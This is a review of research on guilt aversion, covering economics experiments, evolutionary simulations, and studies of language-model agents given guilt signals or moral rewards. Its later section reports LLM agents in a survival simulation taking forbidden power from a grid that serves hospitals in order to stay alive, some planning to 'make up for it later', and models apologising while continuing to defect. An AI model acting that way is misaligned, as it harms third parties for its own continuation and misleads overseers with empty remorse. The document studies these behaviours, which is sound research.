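People may dislike lying, whatever their partner expects. Charness and Dufwenberg argue against this with a regression that compares Bs who could write messages with Bs who could only receive them. They find no significant difference between the two groups after accounting for the guesses. However, their estimates imply that, at a guess of 60%, the Bs who could write were about 20 percentage points more likely to roll. The samples are too small to show whether that gap is real.

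### The false-consensus problem

The false-consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think as they do, could produce the pattern in the table without any guilt. Suppose half of the Bs roll because they like sharing, and every B thinks that 60% of the other Bs are like them and that the As know this. The Bs who roll will guess 60%, and those who don't will guess 40%. Beliefs then correlate with choices only because each B's own inclination shapes the guess. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out.

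Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing guilt aversion*, removed the need to guess by telling each decision maker what their partner had actually predicted. The partners did not know that anyone would see their predictions, so they had no reason to exaggerate them, and the decision makers knew this too. In three experiments with 455 students in Sweden and Norway, Ellingsen and colleagues found almost no relation between the predictions and what people did:

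| Game | Pairs analysed | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | −0.075 | −0.28 to 0.14 |
| Trust game with a choice of how much to return | 88 | 0.085 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's game | 44 | −0.071 | −0.36 to 0.23 |

The intervals were calculated from the correlations and sample sizes. The pooled correlation across the three experiments is about −0.01, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.13. Charness and Dufwenberg's test statistics correspond to correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. If expectations influence behaviour in this setting, the average effect is much smaller than the 2006 results suggested.

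In Ellingsen and colleagues' version of Charness and Dufwenberg's game, 61% of the Bs rolled, so these students were not especially selfish. The Bs who rolled had seen an average prediction of 42%, compared with 46% for those who did not. In the dictator game, recipients expected 32% of the money on average and got 24%. Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that people may share because they prefer a fairer distribution or care about pride and shame.

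### Varying expectations in other ways

In *A Note on Testing Guilt Aversion*, Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens compared three ways of measuring second-order beliefs. They asked people what they thought their partner expected, told them what the partner expected, or had them choose an action for each of several possible expectations. The first and third methods gave similar results, but the second gave different ones.

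This is evidence that projection does not explain everything. When one person makes a choice for each expectation on a list, their underlying generosity stays the same throughout, so any change in their choices must be a response to the expectation. However, the list may itself suggest to people that expectations *ought* to matter. An earlier study by Bellemare and other colleagues corrected for false consensus statistically. According to Bracht and Regner (2011), in *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, that study found a substantial false-consensus effect, but guilt aversion remained significant after the correction.

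Bracht and Regner measured people's proneness to guilt a week before having them play Charness and Dufwenberg's game. Their questionnaires described everyday mistakes and asked people how they would react. People more prone to guilt cooperated more, particularly those who expected to feel bad about their own behaviour. The answers came before the game, so people's choices cannot have caused them, and the link does not depend on what people said about their beliefs after choosing. But people prone to guilt may feel guilty about being unfair as well as about disappointing others.

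In some sessions, A also learned what B had done. This raised cooperation by about 10%, which fits guilt from blame.

Researchers have also tried to separate the effect of promises from the effect of expectations. Christoph Vanberg (2008) had some players change partners after they exchanged messages, so a player could meet someone who expected cooperation because of somebody else's promise. People tended to keep their own promises but did not feel similarly bound by another player's, even though the new partner's expectations were just as high. This suggests that they cared more about keeping their word than about disappointing their partner.

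Later results are mixed. *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2024) reviews this dispute and cites Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), who varied beliefs directly and found that people who had made a promise tried not to disappoint the other person. They proposed a "conditional" form of guilt aversion to explain this. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues found evidence in 2019 that people keep their word for its own sake, and in 2023 that people try to live up to others' expectations. A penalty that applies only to expectations the agent itself created would fit much of this evidence better than a penalty that applies to every expectation.

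### Guilt or fairness

In most trust games, keeping the money both disappoints the partner and makes the payoffs unequal. Stringhi's 2026 experiment separates guilt aversion from inequality aversion by making the trustor richer. In the control group, each player got €4 if the trustor stopped and €8 if the trustor continued and the trustee shared. If the trustee took the money instead, the trustee got €11 and the trustor got nothing. In the treatment group, all the trustor's payoffs doubled and the trustee's stayed the same.

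Guilt aversion predicts more sharing in the treatment group, since a trustor who was hoping for €16 loses more than one who was hoping for €8. Inequity aversion predicts less, because sharing now leaves the trustee €8 behind. The 128 participants played eight rounds, each with a new partner:

| | Control | Trustor's payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Trustors who continued | 34.4% | 14.1% |
| Trustees who shared | 44.1% | 20.3% |
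| Trustees' average second-order belief about sharing | 35% | 20% |

Sharing fell by more than half. Second-order beliefs also fell, which by itself would reduce guilt, but the amount at stake had doubled. Multiplying the two gives the amount that trustees believed trustors expected, which was €2.80 in the control group (35% of €8) and €3.20 in the treatment group (20% of €16). Guilt aversion therefore predicts about the same amount of sharing or slightly more, even with the lower beliefs that trustees reported. By Stringhi's classification, only one of the 64 trustees behaved as guilt aversion predicts, and nine as inequity aversion predicts.

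*The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* (van Baar, Chang and Sanfey, 2019) describes a game that can distinguish the two motives in the same person. An investor sends money to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies it by 2, 4 or 6. The investor always believes the multiplier is 4, and only the trustee knows the true figure. Suppose an investor sends 10 and expects half of the resulting 40 back. A trustee who wants to meet that expectation always returns 20, while one who wants equal payoffs returns 10, 20 or 30, depending on the multiplier.

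Van Baar and colleagues found people of both kinds. They also found people they called moral opportunists, who followed whichever of the two rules cost them less money. In the example, a moral opportunist would split the money equally when the multiplier was 2 and meet the investor's expectation when it was 6. Because people differ in this way, a single θ estimated from a group would describe few of them well.

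Brain studies offer some support for treating guilt and inequity aversion as different motives. In *Triangulating the Neural, Psychological, and Economic Bases of Guilt Aversion* (2011), Chang, Smith and colleagues scanned trustees while they decided how much to return. When trustees returned what they thought the investor expected, activity was higher in several regions, including the insula. When they returned less, activity was higher in regions associated with reward. The trustees again reported their own beliefs, so the false-consensus problem remains. Insula activity also does not by itself identify guilt, because the insula responds to many unpleasant experiences.

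Nihonsugi, Ihara and Haruno (2015) changed brain activity by applying a weak current to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and self-control. Stimulation made people's choices depend more on guilt but did not change how much they depended on inequity. Nguyen and colleagues cite this result as their evidence for treating guilt and inequity as separate motives. It shows that one can change without the other, but not that guilt is the stronger motive or that the formula for guilt is right.

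### Expectations that are too high

The standard formula treats all expectations alike, but people respond differently depending on how high an expectation is and whether they consider it legitimate. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval cite experiments by Khalmetski, by Balafoutas and Fornwagner, and by Danilov and colleagues in which dictators gave more as the recipient's expectation rose, but only up to a point, beyond which they gave less. They also cite experiments in which people were more likely to act on an expectation they considered legitimate.

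An inverted U does not seem to explain the results of Ellingsen and colleagues, although its rising and falling parts can cancel out in an overall correlation and hide a real response to expectations. Only six of their 84 dictators faced an expectation of more than half the money, and leaving those six out only moved the correlation from −0.075 to −0.008.

Jensen and Kozlovskaya (2016), in *A Representation Theorem for Guilt Aversion*, criticise the standard formula for a related reason. In a dictator game, a person with θ below 1 gives nothing. With θ of 1 or more, every possible donation is an equilibrium, so almost no result could contradict the theory. Real donations follow a clearer pattern. The paper cites Christoph Engel's meta-analysis of 129 dictator-game experiments, in which people gave 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, and fewer than 10% gave more than 60%.

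Jensen and Kozlovskaya propose replacing the player's own payoff with its logarithm:

utility = log(own payoff) − θ × let-down

Each dollar then matters more to a player who has fewer left. Suppose a dictator has $10 and θ is 0.25 on this new scale. Giving another dollar reduces the guilt penalty by 0.25 and lowers the value of the dictator's remaining money by about 1 divided by the number of dollars left. Giving is therefore worthwhile until $4 is left. The dictator will meet any expectation up to $6 and will give $6 if the recipient expects more. In general, the most the dictator will give is the total sum minus 1/θ.

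This prevents an extreme expectation from leading someone to give everything away, but it makes giving level off at high expectations instead of falling as it did in the experiments. It would also need changes before a learning agent could use it, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and an abandoned stag hunter earns zero.

### Whose expectations count

Under Battigalli and Dufwenberg's definition, someone with nothing at stake cannot be let down. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval tested this in a game whose three players started with 170, 100 and 30 units of money, each unit worth €0.10. Player A could send 25 units to player B, who then either kept 20 and passed on 5, or passed on all 25. The experimenters doubled whatever B passed on.

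The money sent to B came from either A or C, and any money B returned went to either A or C, which made four games. In one of them, for example, A sent some of C's money to B, and B decided how much of it to return to C. None of A's money was at stake in this game, and B's decision did not affect A's earnings, so the standard guilt penalty toward A is zero. Depending on the treatment, B chose how much to return for different possible beliefs of either A or C.

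About 26% of the Bs behaved as guilt aversion predicts, passing on the full amount when the other player expected it strongly enough. This share did not differ significantly across the four games. People responded to the expectations of players who had nothing to lose about as often as to those of players who had something to lose. It also made no significant difference whether the disappointed player had taken part in the decision.

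A guilt penalty that compares payoffs would miss these cases. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval conclude that people respond to what others expect them to *do*, including for a third person. Alternatively, people may treat an expectation as a sign of what most people would consider right, in which case they might follow it without minding anyone's disappointment.

The same study classed fewer than 5% of the Bs as inequity-averse, while Stringhi found inequity aversion to be much more common than guilt aversion. The designs probably explain part of this contrast, because each brings out the motive whose trigger it varies. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval asked people to choose for a range of expectations, in games where no choice could make any two players' payoffs equal or change who was richest. Stringhi did not ask people to respond to different expectations, and doubled one player's payoffs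 so that the inequality was hard to miss.

If only about a quarter of people respond to expectations, that would also help explain the weak correlations in Ellingsen and colleagues' experiments. Each decision maker saw only one expectation, so differences in how generous people are could easily hide the response of a minority.

### Inducing guilt in others

If some people act to avoid guilt, others can profit by making them feel guilty. In an experiment on deliberate guilt induction, player A decided whether to trust player B, who could then choose an outcome that paid A 10 and B 4, or a selfish one that paid B 6 and A either 0 or 6. A usually knew whether the selfish choice would pay A 0 or 6, and could tell B or keep quiet. To make B feel as guilty as possible, A should reveal a payoff of 0 and hide a payoff of 6.

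The As did not take full advantage of this, but it would have worked. The Bs were most likely to choose the generous outcome when they knew A would otherwise get nothing, and least likely when they knew A would otherwise get 6. Ordinary concern for A's payoff could produce the same pattern, because the generous choice gives A 10 more in the first case and only 4 more in the second.

A learning agent with a guilt penalty would be easier to exploit than these players, who could doubt what they heard or resent the pressure. Anyone who can make the agent overestimate what they expect of it can steer its behavior.

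### Avoiding knowledge of harm

People can also avoid guilt by not finding out what their choices do to others. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports a dictator game in which one option paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and the other paid each of them $5. When dictators knew these payoffs, 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, the dictator still got $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but the recipient's payoffs were hidden. They were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case the $6 option was better for both players. Dictators could find out by clicking a button, at no cost, but 44% did not. When the payoffs were the same as before, only 38% of dictators chose the equal split. Many people who would have been generous if they had known the recipient's payoffs therefore seem to have preferred not to find out.

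The same tendency appears well beyond American students. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 7,978 people. They were more generous when they received information about the consequences of their choices than when they could avoid it. The information had a larger effect on people who were more prone to guilt, but not in countries with more guilt-prone populations.

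Being observed by strangers made almost no difference, which suggests that people were responding more to their own conscience than to their reputation. By contrast, Bracht and Regner found that players cooperated more when their partner learned what they had done, perhaps because an injured partner's opinion matters more than a stranger's. Molho and colleagues varied what people knew about the consequences of their choices, but not what anyone expected of them. Their results are therefore strong evidence that people avoid feeling responsible for harm, but they do not show that people judge that harm by what the victim expected.

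## Simulations of guilt in evolving populations

Guilt-prone agents give up gains that other agents take, so they may earn less and gradually disappear from a group, even if guilt helps the group cooperate. Researchers have used evolutionary game theory to work out when guilt-prone agents can survive.

### How strategies spread

Agents in these models do not learn from their own rewards. Each one follows a fixed strategy, plays against others, and now and then compares its payoff with another agent's and may copy that agent's strategy. In the main models of guilt, agent A copies agent B with probability

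1 / (1 + e^(−β × (B's payoff − A's payoff)))

Here β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. With β = 1, A copies B 50% of the time if they earn the same, 73% if B earns 1 more, and 95% if B earns 3 more. Agents also switch to a random strategy, but so rarely that a new strategy usually takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Researchers can therefore calculate the share of time the population spends on each strategy.

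Risk dominance, which favours hare in the Stag Hunt, also predicts which way a population tends to move. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if it earns more when each makes up half of the population:

A against A + A against B > B against A + B against B

In a large population, a single A is then more likely to take over a group of Bs than the reverse.

### Guilt toward every partner

*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) gives each agent a count of its wrongs and a guilt threshold. Every defection that the agent regards as wrong adds 1 to the count. Once the count reaches the threshold, the agent can reduce it by 1 by taking on a guilt cost γ, which is not the discount factor used in reinforcement learning. This cost represents an apology or self-punishment, and the partner gains nothing from it. An agent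 with a threshold of zero feels guilty after a single defection, and one with an infinite threshold never does.

The agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 10 rounds with the same partner. In each round, an agent can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. With b = 2 and c = 1, both get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1.

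Guilt-prone agents start by defecting. "Reformers" then pay γ and cooperate from the second round on. "Repeat offenders" pay γ after every defection but keep defecting. (Both names are shorthand for the codes in the original paper.)

In the first version of the model, reformers feel guilty whatever their partner does. In the second, they feel guilty only if the partner cooperated or also paid for defecting, and otherwise they keep defecting at no cost. Over 10 rounds, the totals are:

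| Type of reformer | Earns with its own kind | Earns with a defector | Defector earns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty toward everyone | 9 − γ | −9 − γ | 18 |
| Guilty only if the partner cooperates or shows guilt | 9 − γ | 0 | 0 |

Reformers that feel guilty toward everyone cannot outcompete defectors. In an even mix of the two, reformers score (9 − γ) + (−9 − γ) = −2γ, while defectors score 18. Defectors took over in simulations of this version at every guilt cost tested.

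### Guilt toward partners that show it too

The second type of reformer loses nothing to a defector beyond what any defector would. It is risk-dominant over defectors when γ is below 9. It also has to withstand repeat offenders, which display guilt and then exploit the reformer's return to cooperation. A repeat offender earns 18 − 10γ from a reformer and −10γ from its own kind, so reformers come out ahead only when γ is above 1. In general, the condition is

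c < γ < (number of rounds − 1) × (b − c)

The lower limit on the penalty protects against faked guilt. If the penalty lowers an agent's payoff by less than cooperating would, the agent does better by accepting the penalty and defecting again.

Reformers can meet this condition without being the most common type. With b = 2, they were the most common only for γ between about 1 and 1.5, although the condition allows anything up to 9. When γ is above 1, plain cooperators, which never defect and never incur the penalty, do better than reformers and gradually replace them. But plain cooperators cannot defend themselves against defectors, so defectors replace them until reformers come back. With γ = 1.1, the population consisted of reformers 67% of the time and defectors 30% of the time. With b = 4, reformers were the most common type for γ up to about 5.

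Pereira and colleagues also tried thresholds above zero, which let agents defect several times before they feel guilty. This leaves fewer rounds to make up for the guilt penalty. When b = 2, raising the threshold from zero to 5 lowers the upper limit on γ from 9 to 4. Longer games raise the limit, which reaches 99 in a 100-round game with a threshold of zero.

### When paying attention has a cost

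To feel guilty only toward the right partners, an agent has to find out whether they feel guilty too. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, put a price on this, the social cost γ_s. They published the final version of the study in 2025 as *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*. They call guilt that depends on the partner "social" and guilt toward everyone "non-social", and let six strategies compete:

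| Strategy | Code | Behaviour | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | C | always cooperates | none |
| Defector | D | always defects | none |
| Non-social reformer | DGCN | defects once, then cooperates | γ once |
| Non-social repeat offender | DGDN | always defects | γ every round |
| Social reformer | DGCS | defects, then cooperates if the partner cooperated or showed guilt | γ once if it feels guilty, and γ_s whenever it defects |
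| Social repeat offender | DGDS | always defects | γ_s every round, and γ when it feels guilty |

A social reformer pays γ_s once when it meets its own kind and ten times when it meets a defector, since it never stops defecting there. With b = 2 and c = 1, it is therefore risk-dominant over defectors when

γ + 11γ_s < 9

It also has to beat both kinds of repeat offender, which requires γ to be slightly above 1. Together, these conditions limit γ_s to less than 0.72. If γ_s is 0.5, for example, γ must be between about 1.06 and 3.5.

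Non-social reformers cooperate with social reformers just as well but avoid γ_s, so they can replace the social reformers. Defectors then exploit the non-social reformers and take over. Social reformers can later displace the defectors if the condition above holds, so the population can cycle through the three strategies.

In a well-mixed group of 100, where any agent can meet any other, social guilt did best when γ_s was small and γ was close to the cost of cooperating. Non-social guilt did not survive. Cooperation was higher with b = 4 than with b = 2.

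### Why networks protect guilt-prone agents

Cimpeanu and colleagues then restricted who could meet whom. In one set of simulations, 900 agents sat on a square lattice and each played with its four neighbours. In another, 1,000 agents formed scale-free networks, in which most agents have few neighbours and a few "hubs" have many; the average was again four. Agents added up their payoffs from all their neighbours and copied only those neighbours. Each run lasted a million steps. The results are averages over the last 100,000 steps of each run, with 30 runs per setting on the lattice and 200 on the scale-free networks.

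On the lattice with b = 2 and γ_s at 0 or 0.1, social reformers dominated for γ from about 1 to 8, a much wider range than in well-mixed groups. Some non-social reformers also survived at intermediate values of γ and when γ_s was above zero. They did best on scale-free networks with b = 4, where they were common at almost all the costs tested and cooperation was higher than on the lattice.

Guilt-prone agents benefit from networks because copying creates clusters of similar neighbours. On a lattice with b = 4 and γ = 1, a non-social reformer on a straight border with defectors has three reformer neighbours and one defector neighbour. It gains 2.6 per round from each reformer and loses 1 to the defector, for a total of 6.8. The defector opposite has only one reformer to exploit and earns 3.6. If that defector compares itself with the reformer, it copies the reformer 96% of the time. In an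 evenly mixed population with the same payoffs, defectors would earn more than twice as much as reformers.

With b = 2, the same calculation gives the reformer 1.4 and the defector 1.8, so a straight border moves slowly in the defectors' favour. This fits the finding that non-social guilt does better when cooperation is more valuable.

Guilt does not fully explain this cooperation. With b = 4, a plain cooperator on the same border would earn 8 against the defector's 4, an even larger advantage than the reformer's. On the lattice with b = 4, plain cooperators were the most common type over a wide range of costs, and social reformers dominated only when γ was high.

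### Apologies and fakers

In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) studied what guilt can do when agents sometimes defect by accident, which the agents in the simulations above never do. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In the main simulations, each round has a 95% chance of leading to another, so a game lasts 20 rounds on average, and players do the opposite of what they intend 1% of the time.

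A "grim trigger" player cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game, so one accidental defection can ruin a long partnership. Guilt-prone players follow the same rule, but they apologize when they defect by accident and forgive a partner that apologizes. Fakers always defect and always apologize, and a fake apology succeeds with probability p.

Making players give up some payoff to apologize deters fakers more than guilt-prone players, because fakers have to apologize every round. If fake apologies always worked, a faker would earn 3 minus the amount given up in each round with a guilt-prone player. Two guilt-prone players earn about 2 each, so the amount would have to be more than 1 to keep fakers out. It can be smaller if fake apologies sometimes fail, because the guilt-prone player then stops cooperating with the faker.

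Rosenstock and O’Connor ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, with different starting mixes of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone players and fakers. The population ended up either all guilt-prone or all defecting. When 95% of fake apologies worked, guilt-prone players took over most often with an apology cost of 0.4. When 90% worked, the best of the costs they tried was 0.2. When fakes worked much less often, any apology cost made guilt-prone players less likely to take over, because it mainly hurt them. Guilt-prone players also did better when games lasted longer and when the apology cost was higher for fakers than for sincere players.

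Fakers never took over permanently. Once there was nobody left to fool, defectors that did not apologize earned more than the fakers. Faking can therefore eliminate guilt from a population without succeeding in the long run.

Language models make the problem of fakers worse. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, a 2025 article about the work of Cimpeanu and colleagues, Rosenstock points out that for a current chatbot "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry". A misaligned system could express remorse and then repeat the behavior. She also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single simulation study, because the results depend on many assumptions.

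### What the simulations leave out

The agents in these simulations lose payoff when they defect or apologize, and the amount does not depend on what their partner expected. They have no second-order beliefs, so they cannot let anyone down in the economists' sense. *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, a companion paper by Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, contrasts their model with one that adds a guilt-aversion term to a player's utility. The simulated agents also acquire guilt by copying others or by mutation, whereas a reinforcement learning agent keeps the penalty its designer chose and changes its behaviour in response.

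*On the transmission of guilt aversion and the evolution of trust* comes closer to the economists' definition of guilt aversion. It uses psychological game theory to study how parents pass guilt aversion to their children. If people can see how guilt-averse others are, the share of highly guilt-averse people never falls, and trust reaches its maximum. If they cannot, people with different levels of guilt aversion always coexist.

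In the trust game where Bob can share and get 2, or keep everything and get 4, whether guilt aversion benefits him depends on whether Ann can see it. If she can, she trusts a guilt-averse Bob, who earns 2, and stays out when Bob is selfish, leaving him with 1. If she cannot tell them apart and trusts both, the selfish Bob earns 4 and the guilt-averse Bob earns 2. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models a more complicated case, in which the abilities to feign preferences and to detect feigned ones evolve along with the preferences themselves.

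### A fixed penalty among selfish agents

A trained agent with a belief-based penalty can also be exploited if it feels guilt toward everyone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish partner may plan to defect and correctly expect the agent to cooperate, which would give the partner 5. If the agent defects, the partner gets 1, so the let-down is 4 and the agent's shaped reward is 1 − 4θ. If the agent cooperates, its reward is 0. The agent therefore keeps cooperating with the partner that exploits it when θ is above 1/4.

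An agent with θ = 0.5, below the 2/3 needed for mutual cooperation, has enough guilt for a selfish partner to exploit but too little to keep it from defecting on a partner that cooperates. Guilt induction works similarly on people. ToMAGA's mixed-group tournament does not show whether such exploitation happens in training, because Nguyen and colleagues reported the group's earnings but not whether the lone ToMAGA agent earned less than its partners.

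A designer could copy social guilt by applying the penalty only when the partner cooperated or has the same penalty. The agent would then defect against the selfish partner above. But this change would weaken the penalty in the Stag Hunt, where guilt toward a hare hunter can lead an agent to try stag. Protection from selfish partners is also less necessary there, since a selfish agent earns more by hunting stag too if its partner reliably does.

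Some evidence suggests that a learner with a suitable social objective can do well beside a selfish one. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of learners that repeatedly try small changes to their strategies. Selfish learners keep a change if it raises their own payoff. Social learners keep changes that raise the pair's total payoff when the two are earning similar amounts, and otherwise keep changes that narrow the gap between their payoffs. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, while most pairs with one social learner did.

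The social learner succeeds by cooperating conditionally, which makes cooperation the best response for its selfish partner. Its concern for equal payoffs also keeps the partner from exploiting it, but a guilt penalty doesn't provide this protection. When McAvoy and colleagues let the learning rules compete, selfish learning lost its advantage in many games, as long as agents changed their learning rules much more slowly than their strategies. A penalty that stays fixed throughout training resembles this slow case. In repeated Stag Hunts, even two social learners sometimes got stuck in a poor outcome, though less often than two selfish learners did.

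In the simulations, γ is subtracted from the payoff that determines which agents others copy, whereas a guilt penalty in reinforcement learning reduces only the training reward. If a company later chooses between agents by their material payoffs, the penalty does not count against the guilt-averse agent, though any money it gave up by cooperating does. But a penalty that doesn't reduce material payoffs cannot show a partner that the guilt is real. With γ at zero in material terms, repeat offenders beat social reformers, so the partner would need other evidence, such as the agent's reward function or a record of how it behaved after earlier defections.

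## Language-model agents given a guilt signal

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A program can use the model as an agent by describing the current situation in words, asking it for an action and carrying that action out. A designer can add a sentence about guilt to the description, which affects the model's next action without changing the model. The designer can also train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, with a reward that falls when the model harms someone.

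A guilt penalty in the strict sense requires fine-tuning, because an agent that only reads a sentence about its guilt does not lose any reward. If the sentence changes the agent's behavior, it is presumably because the model has learned from human writing that guilty people tend to stop what they are doing and make amends.

### A guilt sentence in a survival game

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tried the sentence method in a simulation called DECIDE-SIM. Four copies of the same model try to last 13 turns. Each agent uses 1 unit of power per turn and shuts down permanently if it runs out. It can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 from the city's power grid, which is forbidden. The prompt explains that the grid powers hospitals and homes, and that tapping it harms people. Agents can also send messages, and they can give each other power if they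 meet at a discussion table.

In the scarce version, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to survive. The battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each takes 2.5. In the moderate and ample versions, agents start with 15 or 30 units, so they can survive without taking anything.

The 11 models behaved very differently without a guilt signal. Under scarcity, agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, but they shared the battery badly and only 45% of them survived. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents tapped the grid on 69% of their turns, or 36 times per run, and Qwen 2.5 72B agents did so on 60%. One tap per agent would have kept them all alive to the end, so few of these taps were needed for survival.

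Mohammadi and Yavari then gave Gemini and Qwen a "guilt" variable. Tapping the grid sets it to 10, and it falls by 1 each turn. For about three turns after a tap, the agent's description of its situation includes a sentence reporting strong guilt and "an impulse to rectify my mistake". Another variable rises when agents exchange power or gather at the discussion table, which adds a sentence about satisfaction and connection to the group.

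With these sentences, the share of turns spent tapping the grid under scarcity fell from 69% to 15% for Gemini and from 60% to 13% for Qwen. All the agents still survived. Some apologized after tapping the grid or gave power to other agents, but none of that power went back to the hospitals.

The guilt sentence appears only after an agent's first tap, which already gives it enough power for the whole game. The agent therefore never has to choose between avoiding guilt and staying alive. When Mohammadi and Yavari also stored a record of each tap and the guilt that followed, Qwen agents averaged 3.9 taps per run under scarcity, or about one per agent. The record seems to have prevented repeat taps but not the first one. In the economists' theory, by contrast, the prospect of guilt can prevent the first offence.

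### Comparing the signal with a prompt

Mohammadi and Yavari argue that their system works much better than putting moral rules in the prompt. In their prompt-only condition, agents read from the start that tapping the grid makes them feel guilty and want to rectify their mistake, and that exchanging power feels satisfying. The table gives the average number of taps per run for all four agents together, over 10 runs:

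| Resources | Model | No signal | Prompt only | Signal | Signal and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Gemini | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Scarce | Qwen | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Moderate | Gemini | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Moderate | Qwen | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Ample | Gemini | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Ample | Qwen | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Without memory, the signal clearly outperformed the prompt only for Qwen under scarcity. For Gemini under scarcity, the prompt alone produced nearly all of the improvement. With ample resources, both models tapped the grid less with the prompt than with the signal, although Qwen's prompt-only results varied too much between runs for its difference to mean much. The prompt may have done well when agents didn't need extra power because an advance warning can prevent a first tap.

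Adding memory makes the signal better than the prompt in five of the six rows. But Mohammadi and Yavari did not test the prompt with a memory of past taps, so the memory alone may account for the gain. Nor did they test a neutral reminder, such as "You broke the rule on turn 4", shown at the same moments as the guilt sentence. So we can't tell from the experiment whether the mention of guilt matters or whether any well-timed reminder would have the same effect.

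The prompt-only condition may also have been a weak comparison. Some of its agents planned to tap the grid and make up for it later, which Mohammadi and Yavari call "transactional morality". The prompt almost suggests this plan, since agents read in advance that an impulse to put things right will follow a tap. A prompt that simply repeated the ban more forcefully might have worked better.

Removing one sentence at a time shows that the two models responded differently. Under scarcity, removing the guilt sentence raised Gemini's taps from 8.2 to 33.1, while removing the satisfaction sentence raised them only to 8.8, so the guilt sentence clearly accounted for most of the effect. But with ample resources, the satisfaction sentence alone cut Qwen's taps from 19.7 to 4.3, close to the 3.6 with both sentences. Part of the satisfaction sentence's effect may come from location, because it rewards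 agents for sitting at the discussion table, where they cannot tap the grid.

Mohammadi and Yavari also report that cooperative behaviour rose by more than 1,000% in some conditions. Most of that increase was in messages and invitations. Under scarcity, Gemini agents went from 0.2 of these per run to 10.9, while gifts of power rose from none to 2.3. The prompt-only agents made 5.5 gifts.

The guilt variable also responds only to one listed act, regardless of what the other agents expected. Suppose an agent in the scarce version takes 5 units from the battery, leaving 5 for three others who need 2.5 each. At least one of them must now shut down, tap the grid or rely on a gift. If they had expected an equal share, a guilt-averse agent would be penalized, but the variable in DECIDE-SIM stays at zero. Mohammadi and Yavari acknowledge that agents should learn to identify harmful acts for themselves.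 The two models they tested with the signal are also several generations old, so current ones may respond differently.

Apologies are weak evidence that a guilt signal has worked. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) found in *From Apology to Action* that newer models' apologies did not always match their next move in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mistral Large 3 apologized after its opponent exploited it, then kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated.

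### Moral rewards in fine-tuning

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used PPO to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One of their rewards subtracts 3 whenever the model defects against an opponent that cooperated on the previous turn. Another, which they call utilitarian, adds the two players' payoffs, much like the prosocial reward of Peysakhovich and Lerer.

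The penalty of 3 resembles a guilt penalty with a very simple estimate of the partner's expectation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with θ = 1 also loses 3 if it defects on a partner that expected mutual cooperation. But a guilt penalty would shrink if the partner had stopped expecting cooperation, whereas Tennant and colleagues' penalty depends only on the partner's last move. Their penalty is therefore easy to compute and doesn't require the model to estimate the partner's beliefs. The model can also defect against a recent defector without penalty, which gives it some of the protection that "social" guilt provides in evolving populations.

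The fine-tuned models learned to cooperate, and moral rewards could undo selfish play learned in earlier training. Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games with new labels for the actions. Some of the moral behaviour carried over, but the utilitarian model kept cooperating even in a game where defecting was better by the utilitarian standard. The models also failed when the researchers restored the original labels but swapped their meanings, so they had apparently learned, in part, to prefer a particular label.

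*MoralReason* (2025) argues that this test provides little evidence about generalization because the new games were so similar to the training game. It describes a method that applies reinforcement learning to a model's moral reasoning as well as its choices. Depending on the training, the method moved models toward utilitarian or duty-based choices in unfamiliar scenarios, but it failed to teach virtue ethics.

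*Pedagogical Games*, published in 2026, provides better evidence of transfer. A model fine-tuned with moral rewards on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The training transferred only when the games were repeated public-goods games, not two-player games, and when the environment suited the model's ability. This is a reason to train agents that have a guilt penalty on group games as well as on two-player games like the Stag Hunt.

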